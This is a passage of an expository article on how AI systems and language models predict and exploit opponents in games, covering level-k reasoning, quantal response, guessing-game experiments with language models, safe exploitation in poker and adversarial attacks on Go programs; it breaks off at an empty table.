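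With the oracle, Leike and colleagues constructed a set of strategies that includes everything an ordinary computer program could play, along with the best responses to a wide range of beliefs about the set. Two players who reason this way can each take the other seriously as a possibility. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, found that the earlier work had not correctly formulated or proved a full solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, and supplied one. They showed that Bayesian players with such beliefs approach an equilibrium in any known, computable game that they repeat for ever. (*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) tackles the problem with reflective oracles and a variant called a reflective universal inductor.)

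This doesn't contradict Foster and Young. They draw the payoffs from a continuous range, where almost every number has an infinite expansion that no program can compute. The oracle results cover only games that a program can compute.

Players who must also learn what game they are in can get stuck, even when their beliefs contain a grain of truth. In an example by Leike and colleagues, two agents play matching pennies. The agent that wants a match repeats heads, heads, tails, while the other always plays heads. The first agent wins two rounds in three, but could win every round by always playing heads. The second wins one round in three, but could win every round by playing the opposite of the first agent's pattern. Each began with a strong belief that any departure from its routine would earn it nothing from then on, so neither tries one and learns that the belief is wrong.

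*Thompson sampling* prevents this. The agent draws one hypothesis at random from its current beliefs, acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true, and then draws again. The randomness makes it try things it would otherwise avoid. Wyeth and colleagues prove that in any computable game, if all players use Thompson sampling, the probability that each is playing an approximately best response tends to one, even if none knew the game at the start. The players may still be badly wrong about situations that never arise.

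No physical machine could carry out the full procedure, because no program can compute a reflective oracle. The closest substitute is a program whose provisional answers eventually settle on the right ones, but nobody can tell when it has run long enough. The convergence results also apply only in the limit of endless play, so they don't guarantee good predictions by any particular round. They do show that unlimited reasoners can model each other without contradiction, which earlier impossibility results had put in doubt.

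### A theorem about language models

Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, claims that ordinary language models that reason will approach equilibrium in repeated games without special training. Kang argues that a language model is better described as drawing one hypothesis about its opponent from its beliefs and responding to that, much as in Thompson sampling, than as maximising exactly. The agent loses little by sampling once it is fairly sure of its opponent's strategy. If it gives one strategy a probability of 90 per cent and another 10 per cent, two independent draws will differ 18 per cent of the time, and on a payoff scale from 0 to 1 its expected loss from sampling is at most 0.18.

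The theorem rests on several assumptions. Everyone sees every action, and each agent considers a finite list of opponent strategies that includes the true one. The evidence must eventually rule out every strategy on the list that would call for a different response. The agents must also carry out the plans they select. Finally, the game must not be one in which every player would do worse by openly fixing on a single action than by mixing. Under these conditions, play eventually stays close to some approximate Nash equilibrium of the remaining game, with probability one. (A further version lets the agents learn their own payoffs from noisy observations.)

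The last condition excludes rock-paper-scissors and matching pennies, where prediction is hardest. The grain of truth, which required an uncomputable oracle to guarantee in general, is an assumption here. Kang cites evidence that language models update on their prompts in a roughly Bayesian way, but a model can update perfectly and still assign no probability to its opponent's actual strategy.

In the experiments, two copies of Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open model, played each other in five games, including the prisoner's dilemma and a game between a seller and a buyer who can't check quality in advance. Each game was run 20 times. Each run lasted at least 200 rounds, and from then on had a 75 per cent chance of continuing after each round. Kang compared three ways of choosing a move and scored rounds 190 to 200. The table shows the range of results across the five games.

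| Method | Matched any equilibrium | Followed a given cooperative plan | Followed the plan, payoffs unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 100% in four games, 0% in one | 0% | 0–10% |
| Predict the next move, then act | 100% | 0% | 0–15% |
| Infer the opponent's strategy, then plan ahead | 100% | 99.5–100% | 73–79% |

Matching any equilibrium was easy, partly because constant mutual defection counted as a success. The methods' results differed on the cooperative plans, since following one means giving up a gain now to benefit in later rounds. But Kang described the plan in the prompt and told each model to expect its opponent to follow it. The planning method also relied on outside software, which simulated a set of candidate strategies and picked the one that earned the most. The results are good evidence that looking ahead matters once a player knows roughly what to expect. They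 provide little evidence about whether a model could work out the strategy of an unfamiliar rational opponent, because the prompt already supplied most of that information.

### Whether smarter players are easier to predict

Greater intelligence on both sides can make players easier to predict, harder to predict or neither, depending on the game. In the game with Left, Centre and Right, a careless column player might choose anything, while a careful one facing a careful opponent will choose Centre. In matching pennies, an opponent can guess correctly 60 per cent of the time against someone who shows heads six times in ten, but only half the time when both players are experts. In chicken, two brilliant drivers can't deduce who will swerve any better than two ordinary ones can.

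## Predicting an irrational opponent

A player can start predicting a rational opponent from the payoffs. If the opponent makes mistakes, the player must also know which mistakes to expect. Economists have developed several theories of how people fall short of best responses and have tested them mainly on a number-guessing game.

### The guessing game

In the 1930s, John Maynard Keynes compared investing to a newspaper competition in which readers pick the six prettiest faces out of a hundred, and the reader whose picks are closest to the consensus wins. Entrants should therefore pick the faces they expect others to pick, knowing that the others are also guessing about each other. *Bounded rationality for relaxing best response and mutual consistency* (2021) traces a numerical version to the economist Hervé Moulin in 1986. Each player chooses a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest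 to two-thirds of the average wins.

The average can't exceed 100, so the target can't exceed 66.7, and guessing higher than that makes no sense. If nobody does, the target can't exceed 44.4, and if everyone realises this too, it can't exceed 29.6. The argument continues down to 0, which is what every player chooses in equilibrium.

Real players choose much higher numbers. In 1995, Rosemarie Nagel ran laboratory versions of the game with targets of one-half and two-thirds of the average. *Strategizing with AI* (Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues, 2025) reports that none of her subjects chose 0 and only 6 per cent chose a number below 10. *Visibility Design and Strategic Reasoning* (2026) gives the average guess in her two-thirds game as 36.7, so the winning number was about 24.5. It also gives averages of 25.5 and 22.1 for two newspaper contests with thousands of entrants each, where the winning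 numbers were about 17 and 15.

### Levels of reasoning

*Level-k* theory explains such guesses by sorting players according to how many steps they reason. A level-0 player doesn't think about the others, and theorists usually assume it picks at random, so its average guess is 50. A level-1 player expects everyone else to be at level 0 and guesses two-thirds of 50, or 33.3. A level-2 player expects everyone else to be at level 1 and guesses 22.2. A level-*k* player guesses 50 × (2/3)^*k*, which falls below 1 at level 10.

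Suppose half of a large group is at level 1 and half at level 2. The average guess is then 27.8 and the target is 18.5. A player who knows the mix guesses 18.5 and wins. The level-2 players miss by 3.7 and the level-1 players by 14.8. A player who chooses the equilibrium number, 0, misses by 18.5 and comes last.

In the *cognitive hierarchy* theory, which Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong published in 2004, each player expects the others to be a mixture of all the lower levels. This is more plausible than believing that everybody else reasons exactly one step less than oneself. The share of players who take *j* steps is e^(−τ) τ^*j* / *j*!, where τ (tau) is the average number of steps. *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models* (Kader and Lee, 2025) gives an example with τ = 1.5, in which a two-step player believes that 40 per cent of the others take no steps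 and 60 per cent take one. That player expects an average of 40 and guesses two-thirds of that, 26.7. A three-step player guesses 23.9. Further steps make little difference, because few players take that many, and the guesses settle at about 22.3. This is also the winning number in such a population, so a player who can reason without limit and knows how far the others reason will guess about 22.3 rather than 0.

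### Noisy responses

Players may also have accurate beliefs and respond to them imprecisely. In the theory of *quantal response*, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995, a player can take any action but takes better ones more often. The probability of an action is proportional to exp(λ × its expected payoff):

P(*a*) = exp(λ*U*(*a*)) / Σ exp(λ*U*(*b*))

Here *U* is the expected payoff, and the sum runs over all available actions *b*. If λ (lambda) is 0, every action is equally likely, regardless of its expected payoff. If λ is very large, the player almost always chooses the best response. In between, mistakes are rarer the more they reduce the player's expected payoff. For example, in chicken against a driver who dares half the time, daring has an expected payoff of 2.5 and swerving has one of 2. A player with λ = 1 will dare 62 per cent of the time, and one with λ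 = 5 will dare 92 per cent of the time.

In a *quantal response equilibrium*, each player responds in this way to the other's actual probabilities, and so accounts for the other's noise. If both drivers have λ = 1, each dares about 57 per cent of the time, between the 50 per cent of random choice and the two-thirds of the ordinary mixed equilibrium.

People seem to differ both in how deeply they reason and in how precisely they choose. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) argues that human choices vary because people reason at a mixture of levels, and that noise alone does not reproduce this variation. Researchers therefore often combine the theories. For instance, *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates both depth of reasoning and precision of choice for people and language models across 144 small games.

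### Five language models in sixteen old experiments

Alekseenko and colleagues tested language models in 16 guessing experiments that other researchers had run with people. They used GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, from 2024, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 4 Maverick, from 2025. Each prompt explained the rules and described the opponents, and each model answered 50 times per experiment with no feedback on the results.

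All five models adjusted their guesses to the description of their opponents in the expected direction. They guessed lower against an academic conference audience than against first-year students, lower against people who had scored well on a test of careful thinking, and higher against angry people than against calm ones. The models mostly chose lower numbers than the people in the original experiments. Alekseenko and colleagues conclude from this that the models treat their competitors as more sophisticated than human players do. HSE University's press statement, *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists*, adds that the models often lose by playing "too smart".

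The paper did not count wins, however, and a guess below the human average is no sign of misjudgement, because the winning number is itself below the average. A fairer test compares the models' average guesses with the winning number. This is possible for four of the experiments with large groups:

| Opponents (target) | People's average | Winning number | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Llama 4 Maverick |
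|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students (one-half) | 27.1 | 13.5 | 12.7 | 9.2 | 20.4 | 19.6 | 2.0 |
| Students (two-thirds) | 36.7 | 24.5 | 16.2 | 14.9 | 22.0 | 22.2 | 2.8 |
| First-year economics students (two-thirds) | 29.3 | 19.5 | 20.6 | 23.3 | 26.1 | 23.7 | 15.9 |
| Game theory conference (two-thirds) | 19.0 | 12.7 | 15.3 | 7.4 | 20.5 | 21.6 | 0.7 |

The models' average guesses were below the winning number in 11 of the 20 cases and above it in nine. Llama 4 Maverick overestimated people every time and guessed too low, but the two GPT models guessed too high more often than too low. Gemini and Llama overreacted to the players' expertise. The winning number was 7 points lower at the conference than among the economics students, while Gemini's average guess was 16 points lower and Llama's 15. Both models apparently expected game theorists to play the equilibrium. But game theorists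 know that others may not play it, and they guessed 19 on average.

The prompt told each model that it had the same skills, knowledge and intelligence as its opponents, so GPT-4o's guess of 26 against economics students could mean that it predicted their play poorly or that it was imitating an economics student well. The prompt's wording also affected the results. When the researchers rewrote it with synonyms, GPT-4o mini's average guess in the second experiment rose from 22.2 to 33.5.

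The two-player version tests only knowledge of the theory, because players do not need to predict their opponent. The target is a third of the sum of the two guesses, which is always closer to the lower guess, so choosing 0 guarantees at least a tie. People often miss this, and in the original experiment only 10 per cent of students and 37 per cent of a conference audience chose 0. None of the language models' explanations included this argument either. Llama 4 Maverick guessed 0.9 on average against the conference audience but 18.7 against students, whereas a player who understood the game would have chosen 0 against both.

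Larger models guessed closer to the equilibrium, which isn't always the winning guess. In a separate test of Llama models in the two-thirds game with students, the average guess was 53.0 for the smallest model, which has 1 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), 34.1 for one with 70 billion, and 17.7 for a 2024 model with 405 billion. The winning number was 24.5, so the two smaller models guessed too high on average and the largest guessed too low.

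### Depth and accuracy

Kader and Lee compared three models that reason at length before answering (o1-preview, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and Claude Sonnet 4 in thinking mode, from 2024 and 2025) with three that do not (GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, from 2023 and 2024). They estimated τ from 100 guesses per model. In the two-thirds game with 11 players, the estimate was 4.4 for o1-preview, 2.4 for GPT-4 and 0.9 for Gemini 1.5 Flash. With two players, o1-preview behaved almost exactly like a fully rational player, so at least one model from 2024 could find the answer that the five models in the other study missed.

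This competence was partly tied to the familiar form of the game. Kader and Lee also changed the target to four-thirds of the average, so that the same reasoning leads up to 100 instead of down to 0. The estimate for o1-preview fell to about 1, and those for the other five models fell to 0. Kader and Lee suggest that the models had mostly seen versions with a target below the average in their training text. (People didn't do well in this version either, with an estimate of 0.4.)

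Kader and Lee treat more steps of reasoning as better performance, but a level-4 guess of 9.9 would have lost to a level-2 guess of 22.2 in Nagel's laboratory. In another game Kader and Lee used, the models mostly reasoned too little. Two players each request and receive between 11 and 20 units of money, and a player who requests exactly one unit less than the other gets 20 more. People mainly reason two or three steps in this game, which means requesting 18 or 17. Against an even mix of those requests, a request for 17 earns 27 on average, while the safe request for 20 earns 20. Apart from Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, the models showed little reasoning beyond the first level, and some of their requests looked random. Across the games, the models did not consistently reason more or less deeply than people.

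*LLM Strategic Reasoning* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tested 22 models and found the deepest strategic reasoning in o1, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, all released in 2024 or early 2025. Longer written reasoning did not consistently produce better decisions.

Estimates of this kind are also fragile. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) correct their earlier study of seven models, which included GPT-4o mini from 2024 and Kimi K2 from 2025. A limit on answer length had caused some models to return nothing, and the software had silently filled the gaps with fixed moves. This invalidated the published profile of Kimi K2. They had also calculated the equilibrium using different payoffs from those in the game the models played.

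In this bluffing game, each player draws a private number from 1 to 6, claims to have that number or a higher one, and decides how high a claim to challenge. In the corrected equilibrium, a player bluffs in two-thirds of the rounds in which it draws 3 or less. The models' actual rates ranged from 11 to 73 per cent. Pechon-Elkins and Chun then tried to predict choices they had set aside for testing. Assuming that each model would keep bluffing at its usual rate worked at least as well as any equilibrium or quantal response formula they tried.

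The researchers no longer treat λ as a measure of rationality. It depends on the units of payoff, so expressing the same stakes in cents instead of dollars divides it by 100. It also depends on how much randomness the operator allows in a model's output. Even a model's usual rate may not carry over to a new description of the same game. When they described the bluffing game differently, GPT-4o mini's rate rose from 8 per cent to about 66 per cent, while that of a Claude Haiku model stayed near 59 per cent. An opponent would need to know how the game was described to GPT-4o mini to predict what it would do.

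### Inferring an opponent's level from its moves

Players seldom know in advance how deeply an opponent reasons. In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, Zhang and Sarkar (2026) tested separately whether language models can respond to an opponent whose level of reasoning is known and whether they can discover an unknown level. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek v4 Pro, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6, all current in 2026. Because their training data probably covered the classic games, Zhang and Sarkar altered three of these games and invented a fourth, designing all four so that each level of reasoning led to a different move.

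In one of the games, two players each choose a number from 50 to 70 and receive that many points. A player gets 24 extra points for choosing exactly 2 below the other player's number, or 8 for choosing exactly 1 below. A level-0 player chooses 70, and each higher level chooses 2 less than the level before it. A level-3 opponent therefore chooses 64, and the best response is 62.

When the prompt described how the opponent reasoned, the models stayed accurate up to ten levels of reasoning, whereas human subjects reach roughly four. Accuracy fell sharply, and by different amounts in different games, when the models could only look up 30 of the opponent's past moves. A computer had generated these moves with quantal response noise. The models usually erred by reasoning the wrong number of steps and rarely miscalculated a best response. They did much better when their written reasoning explicitly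 considered what the opponent was thinking.

So in early 2026, good models could apply the theory but were much less reliable at working out what kind of opponent they were playing. The simulated opponents were probably easier to identify than people would be, because each stuck to a single level of reasoning and made exactly the kind of random errors that the theory describes. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* predicts that people's levels will change during a game.

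### Forecasting people's choices

Asking a language model to predict people's choices is another way to find out what it assumes about them. In 2024, Liu, Geng and colleagues tested five models this way, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, for *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (2025). Using a collection of about 13,000 choices between gambles, such as a sure $4 or an even chance of $10, they compared the models' predictions with people's actual choices and with the rule of always taking the higher expected value.

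When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its forecasts of people's choices had a correlation of 0.94 with the expected-value rule and 0.61 with what people actually chose. People's choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with the rule. Forecasts made without step-by-step reasoning were further from the rule but no closer to people's choices. When asked to predict the choices of monkeys, GPT-4o gave predictions that were closer to the human data than its predictions for humans.

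People make a similar mistake. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o infer a person's preferences from their choices, and its inferences correlated at 0.97 with those of human subjects. Both sets of inferences fit the assumption that the person had chosen rationally. A language model could have picked up this assumption from human writing, in which people often explain one another's behaviour as sensible. In bargaining, a player who assumed this would expect people to accept any offer better than nothing, but people often refuse such offers.

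Gambles involve no opponent, and the models tested on them are now two years old. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on a wide range of experiments from psychology and economics designed to reveal human biases. In tasks about preferences, more advanced models answered more like people, while in tasks about beliefs, the advanced large models often gave the rational answer. However, the experiments tested the models' own choices, and a model that chooses rationally could still be good at predicting people who don't.

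This weakness can probably be fixed. As Liu and colleagues mention, other researchers had already captured people's choices in the same gambles with simple machine-learning programs, and a language model given extra training on those choices did about as well. An advanced AI system with enough records of human behaviour would not have to assume that people are rational, or that they follow level-k or any other theory. It would need those records, however. A system could work out the equilibrium of the guessing game without any data about people, but it could not deduce that students guess about 37.

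### What people expect from AI players

An AI that learns from records of people playing one another may still mispredict them, because people may play differently against a machine. Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025), in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, tested this with 72 students in April 2024. They played the two-thirds game in groups of three for a prize of £3, first against other students and later against ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2, models from 2022 and 2023.

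The average guess was 29 against people and 23 against the language models. The share of students who chose 0 rose from 4.2 to 15.3 per cent. Eleven students chose 0 against the models, and six of them explained that a language model could reason its way to the equilibrium. Four others expected the models to cooperate by choosing the same number as everyone else, so that all three players would share the prize.

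Part of the difference may be due to practice, since everyone played against people first. Without the one session that began with this version of the game, the gap between the averages shrinks from 6 points to about 4 and is no longer statistically significant. The share of zeros still rises, from 5.6 to 16.7 per cent, but with so few students this could also be chance.

The students' expectations were wrong. Both models guessed 50, the number that level-k theory assigns to a player who doesn't think about the others at all. The mistake didn't hurt the students, because against two opponents who guess 50, any lower guess wins, even 0, which makes the target 22.2. In a larger group it would have hurt them. Against 17 opponents who all guess 50, a player who chooses 0 loses, because the target is 31.5 and 50 is closer to it.

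To win, an AI has to allow for how its reputation affects other players' guesses. If it plays against two people who each guess 29, as the students did on average against each other, it hits the target with 16.6. If they guess 23 because they know they are facing an AI, it should choose 13.1. People's opinion of language models has presumably changed since the spring of 2024, so the right correction today could be larger or smaller.

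## Profiting from another player's mistakes

An AI that expects two people to guess 29 each, and so guesses 16.6 instead of the equilibrium 0, is exploiting their mistakes. If it has misjudged them, its own guess is a mistake. This trade-off between gain and risk is easiest to measure in two-player zero-sum games.

### A guarantee and its price

Von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite game of this kind has a *value*. One player can guarantee itself at least this much on average, whatever the other does, and the other can keep it from getting more. If *V*(*a*, *b*) is the first player's expected payoff when the two use the mixed strategies *a* and *b*, the *minimax theorem* states that

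max over *a* of min over *b* of *V*(*a*, *b*) = min over *b* of max over *a* of *V*(*a*, *b*)

In a two-player zero-sum game, the first player picks the strategy with the best worst case, and the second player picks the strategy that keeps the first player's best payoff as low as possible. Together these strategies form a Nash equilibrium, so a player who uses its equilibrium strategy is guaranteed at least its equilibrium expected payoff without knowing anything about its opponent.

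In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the value of the game is 0 and the equilibrium strategy is to play each action a third of the time. Suppose the opponent plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter each. Always playing paper earns an average of 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 a round, always playing rock earns 0, and always playing scissors loses 0.25. The equilibrium strategy earns the average of the three, which is 0. It would earn the same against a perfect player, so it gains nothing from this opponent's mistake.

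A player who always plays paper loses 1 per round once the opponent notices and switches to scissors. Each such loss cancels the profit from four rounds before the switch, so paper is worth playing only if the chance that the opponent has already switched is below one in five.

The usual argument for playing safe assumes that the opponent will anticipate the player's strategy. In *Why you should minimax in two-player zero-sum games*, the player believes that the opponent will be rational and correctly informed whatever strategy the player adopts, and so should choose the strategy with the best worst case. Against a naive opponent, that belief is false. *Equilibrium Play Without Mutual Knowledge of Rationality* (2026) traces the dispute over playing safe back to Daniel Ellsberg's "reluctant duelist" of 1956 and defends equilibrium play without assuming that the players know each other to be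 rational. But this defence only limits a player to the actions used in equilibrium, without fixing their probabilities. The equilibrium in rock-paper-scissors uses all three actions, so the defence doesn't rule out any strategy in that game.

### How far to trust a model of the opponent

A player can compromise by limiting how much it could lose. *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games* (McCracken and Bowling, 2004) introduced *ε-safe* strategies, which fall short of the value of the game by at most a chosen amount ε. With a limit of 1/3, the best strategy against the rock-lover is to play paper two-thirds of the time and rock the rest. This earns about 0.17 a round, two-thirds of the full profit, and loses at most 0.33, a third of what always playing paper could lose. Rock earns nothing against this opponent, but it beats scissors, which the opponent might switch to.

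*Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling, 2007) shows how to compute compromises between equilibrium play and the best response to a predicted strategy in large games. The player assumes that its opponent must follow the predicted strategy in a fraction *p* of the rounds and can do anything in the rest. It then solves this modified game for an equilibrium, and its own strategy in that equilibrium is called the *restricted Nash response*. This response is ordinary equilibrium play when *p* is 0 and the best response to the prediction when *p* is 1.

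Against the opponent who plays too much rock, the player's response depends on *p*. If *p* is below 2/3, the opponent can use its free rounds to balance out the excess of rock, so the player should play rock, paper and scissors a third of the time each. Between 2/3 and 8/9, the player should use the mixture of paper and rock described above. Beyond 8/9, the player should always play paper. Johanson and colleagues proved that whenever *p* is above 0, no other strategy with the same worst case earns more against the predicted opponent.

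They tried this on poker programs that played two-player Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes. They built a model of each of seven programs, typically from 5 million hands, and computed an approximate best response and a restricted response to that model. The table gives winnings in thousandths of a small bet per hand. On this scale, a player who folds every hand loses 750. The first number in each cell is the result against the target program, and the second is the average against the seven other programs in the tournament.

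| Target program | Best response | Restricted response | Near-equilibrium program |
|---|---|---|---|
| A60 | 2,170 / −472 | 582 / 7 | 93 / 51 |
| PsOpti4 | 137 / −167 | 85 / 37 | 36 / 59 |
| S1399 | 118 / −30 | 112 / 50 | 68 / 54 |

A60 was a failed experiment and played very badly, but the near-equilibrium program won only 93 from it when more than 2,000 was available. The best responses were brittle, and every one that Johanson and colleagues had computed for a different program lost to A60. The restricted responses won less from their intended opponents, much less in A60's case, but mostly held their own against other programs.

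A player will rarely have a model of the exact opponent it meets, so the more informative test was against two programs of unknown origin. Johanson and colleagues combined four restricted responses and had an algorithm choose among them based on results over 1,000 hands. This combination won more from the unfamiliar programs than the near-equilibrium program did, while a similar combination of best responses did poorly. *Safe Equilibrium* (2022) extends the approach to games with more players or some shared interests by assuming each opponent follows the prediction only with a certain probability.

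### When exploitation carries no risk

A restricted response still carries some risk. Jeary and Turrini (2023) recount in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* that Tuomas Sandholm and Sam Ganzfried first conjectured that no player could exploit an opponent without risking the value of the game, then disproved this in 2015. A player can exploit an opponent safely by risking only what the opponent's earlier mistakes have already given them.

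Ganzfried and Sandholm called an opponent's strategy a *gift* if it fails to be a best response to one of the player's equilibrium strategies. By playing that equilibrium strategy, the player earns more than the value of the game and can risk the excess later.

Plain rock-paper-scissors has no gifts. Its only equilibrium strategy is to play each move with probability 1/3, and every strategy earns 0 against that, so every strategy is a best response to it. An opponent who plays rock too often makes a real mistake, but a player using the equilibrium strategy gains nothing from it and so has no winnings to risk on exploiting it. Winnings from luck don't count. Suppose a player uses the equilibrium strategy in round 1 and, after a win, switches to always playing paper in round 2. The player wins round 1 a third of the time, and an opponent who anticipates the switch will then play scissors. The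 player therefore loses a third of a point on average over the two rounds.

Suppose the opponent in rock-paper-scissors can also show an empty hand, which loses to everything. An opponent who does this once against the equilibrium mixture gives the player a full point. The player can then risk that point by playing paper in the next round. Even if the opponent plays scissors, the player's total is 0, the same as the equilibrium guaranteed. Poker allows many mistakes of this kind, such as folding an unbeatable hand.

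These guarantees require an exact equilibrium, which nobody can compute for full-scale poker. Jeary and Turrini therefore start from an approximate strategy and guarantee only that the player will do no worse than that strategy's worst case. Their algorithm keeps a running total of what the opponent must have given away in each hand, assuming the opponent otherwise played as harmfully as its cards and actions allow. Once the total covers what the best response could lose in the worst case, the algorithm switches to that response. They tested it on simplified poker. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026), a more recent attempt, likewise works in games that a computer can solve exactly.

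### Steering an opponent that learns

An opponent that learns won't repeat the same mistake forever, but its way of learning may be predictable. Many simple learning rules track what each action would have earned so far and favour the one with the highest total. A good rule of this kind has *no regret*, meaning that in the long run its average payoff is at least what the best single action would have earned against the same moves. In zero-sum games, this guarantees the learner at least the value of the game in the long run. In other games, it leaves the learner open to manipulation, as Yuan Deng, Jon Schneider and Balasubramanian Sivan showed in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (2019). A game much like one of theirs illustrates the method, with the row player as the manipulator and the column player as the learner.

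| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Down** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The manipulator plays Up for 50 rounds. Left then has a score of 5, Right 0 and Middle −50, and the learner has settled on Left. The manipulator switches to Down for 50 more rounds. Left's score soon falls below 0, so the learner moves to Right. Middle would now earn the learner 1 a round, but its score takes all 50 rounds to climb back to 0, so the learner stays on Right and earns nothing while the manipulator collects 2 a round for about 44 rounds. If the manipulator had instead announced a fixed mixture of Up and Down and the learner had responded well, the manipulator would have averaged at most 0.

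The learner has almost no regret, since it ends with about 0 and no single action played every round would have earned it more. But it would have earned 44 more by playing Middle every time it played Right. Deng, Schneider and Sivan proved that if a learner could not, in the long run, have gained by replacing any one action with another in this way, the other player can earn no more than it could have by announcing its strategy in advance.

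In *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (2018), Mark Braverman, Jieming Mao and colleagues found a similar effect in sales. If a buyer's value for an item varies from round to round and the buyer chooses whichever options have paid off best so far, the seller can extract nearly all of the buyer's expected value by offering good terms early and bad ones later. They also designed a learning rule that protects the buyer by leaving the seller no better strategy than charging the single most profitable price every round. (Extortion in the repeated prisoner's dilemma also profits from a partner that adapts to its own payoffs.) These schemes require the manipulator to know roughly how the other player learns.

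### Programs that beat human experts

The best-known poker programs won without trying to exploit their opponents. In 2017, Libratus became the first AI to defeat top professionals at two-player Texas hold'em with unlimited bets. *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) describes a central part of the program. Libratus first worked out a rough strategy for the whole game, then computed a more precise one for whatever part of the game it had reached. The second computation had to take the rest of the game into account, because the right way to play one hand depends on how the player would have bet with other hands. Jeary and Turrini write that such programs aim to play as close to equilibrium as possible. Two years later, Pluribus beat professionals at six-player poker, where an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees anything, and it did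 not adapt to their habits either.

Equilibrium play could win these matches because poker, unlike rock-paper-scissors, gives players many ways to make mistakes that lose against an equilibrium strategy. A near-equilibrium program profits from these mistakes automatically, though the results against A60 suggest that it can miss most of the available profit.

AI programs took longer to master Stratego, a board game in which players hide the ranks of their pieces. DeepMind's program DeepNash reached expert level in 2022 by playing against itself. In 2025, Samuel Sokota and colleagues reported a program that was far better than the best human players and cost only a few thousand dollars to train. It also learned through self-play rather than by studying human mistakes.

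The minimax guarantee applies to an exact equilibrium strategy, but a program trained only by self-play may be far from one in positions that self-play never reaches. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained programs to attack KataGo, a Go program stronger than any human. The attacking programs won more than 97 per cent of their games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although human amateurs could easily beat them. The most effective attack led KataGo to build a large ring of stones, which it did not defend until it was too late to save them. A strong human player learned the method and used it without a computer's help.

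KataGo's developers trained it on such positions. A 2024 follow-up paper, *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (Tseng et al.), tested this defence and two others. Some stopped the original attack, but newly trained attackers beat all three. A skilled system can therefore lose to a much weaker one that exploits a specific weakness. The attackers had an unusual advantage because they could play KataGo as often as they liked while it stayed the same.

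### Language models in unfamiliar games

Language models can attempt any game that someone describes to them, but they play less reliably than Libratus and KataGo, which each play a single game. In *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, Minhua Lin and colleagues found that language models lost to conventional poker algorithms. The models relied on rules of thumb, misread the facts of a hand and sometimes chose moves that contradicted their own reasoning. They did much better with access to a program that computes equilibrium play.

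Poker strategy fills many books and websites, so a model that plays well might only be recalling it. Changing the payoffs of a familiar game can test this. If a win with rock counts double in rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is to play paper half the time and rock and scissors a quarter each. A player who still plays each move a third of the time loses an average of 1/3 of a point per round to someone who always plays rock. Kader and Lee's guessing game, with a target of four-thirds of the average, was a test of this kind, and the models from 2024 and 2025 mostly failed it.

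*GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) tested models on computer-generated games. The models could not have memorised the solutions, though they could still apply general lessons from other games. The generator produces two-player zero-sum card games with betting, hidden cards and unusual rules. In one game, both players may peek at an opposing card at a 50 per cent risk of paying a chip, and kings reduce the value of a hand. Twelve models, ranging from Llama 3.3 70B (released in 2024) to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 (both from September 2026), played 40,412 matches across 50 of these games.

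The newer and larger models were clearly better. The top of the ranking was about three chips a game ahead of the bottom, and the gap was widest in games where the best move depends on what will happen later. The ranking also predicted almost perfectly how models would do in ten newly generated games, and it carried over well to a board game, a market and a negotiation. This is good evidence of a general skill. It fits *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk, 2026), which found that models differ greatly in whether they can work out what a move leads to. Given the formal rules of 35 games, Gemini 2.5 Pro described the next position without error 96 per cent of the time, while Llama 3.3 70B did so 31 per cent of the time. Accuracy fell when the models had to follow several moves in a row.

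Shadarevian and colleagues also solved 27 of their games exactly and had ten models play against the equilibrium strategy. The five strongest models broke even, losing 0.004 chips a deal, which is well within chance, while the three weakest lost 0.88. GPT-6 Astra chose a move that did as well as any other against the equilibrium in 99.1 per cent of its decisions.

Breaking even against an equilibrium player is a weaker achievement than playing the equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, someone who always plays rock also breaks even against an equilibrium player. The strongest models were similarly predictable, almost always giving the same answer in the same position instead of randomising. An opponent who knew their habits could apparently gain only about 0.06 chips a deal, but this estimate assumes that the models' other moves follow the equilibrium, so they may be easier to exploit than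 it suggests.

To test whether models can exploit mistakes, Shadarevian and colleagues had three models write fixed strategies for 20 of the games. Other models then played against these strategies, with or without a full description of the strategy in the prompt. In the five games with an exact solution, a score of 0 means the worst possible response to the strategy and 1 means the best.

| Model | Strategy described | Strategy hidden |
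|---|---|---|
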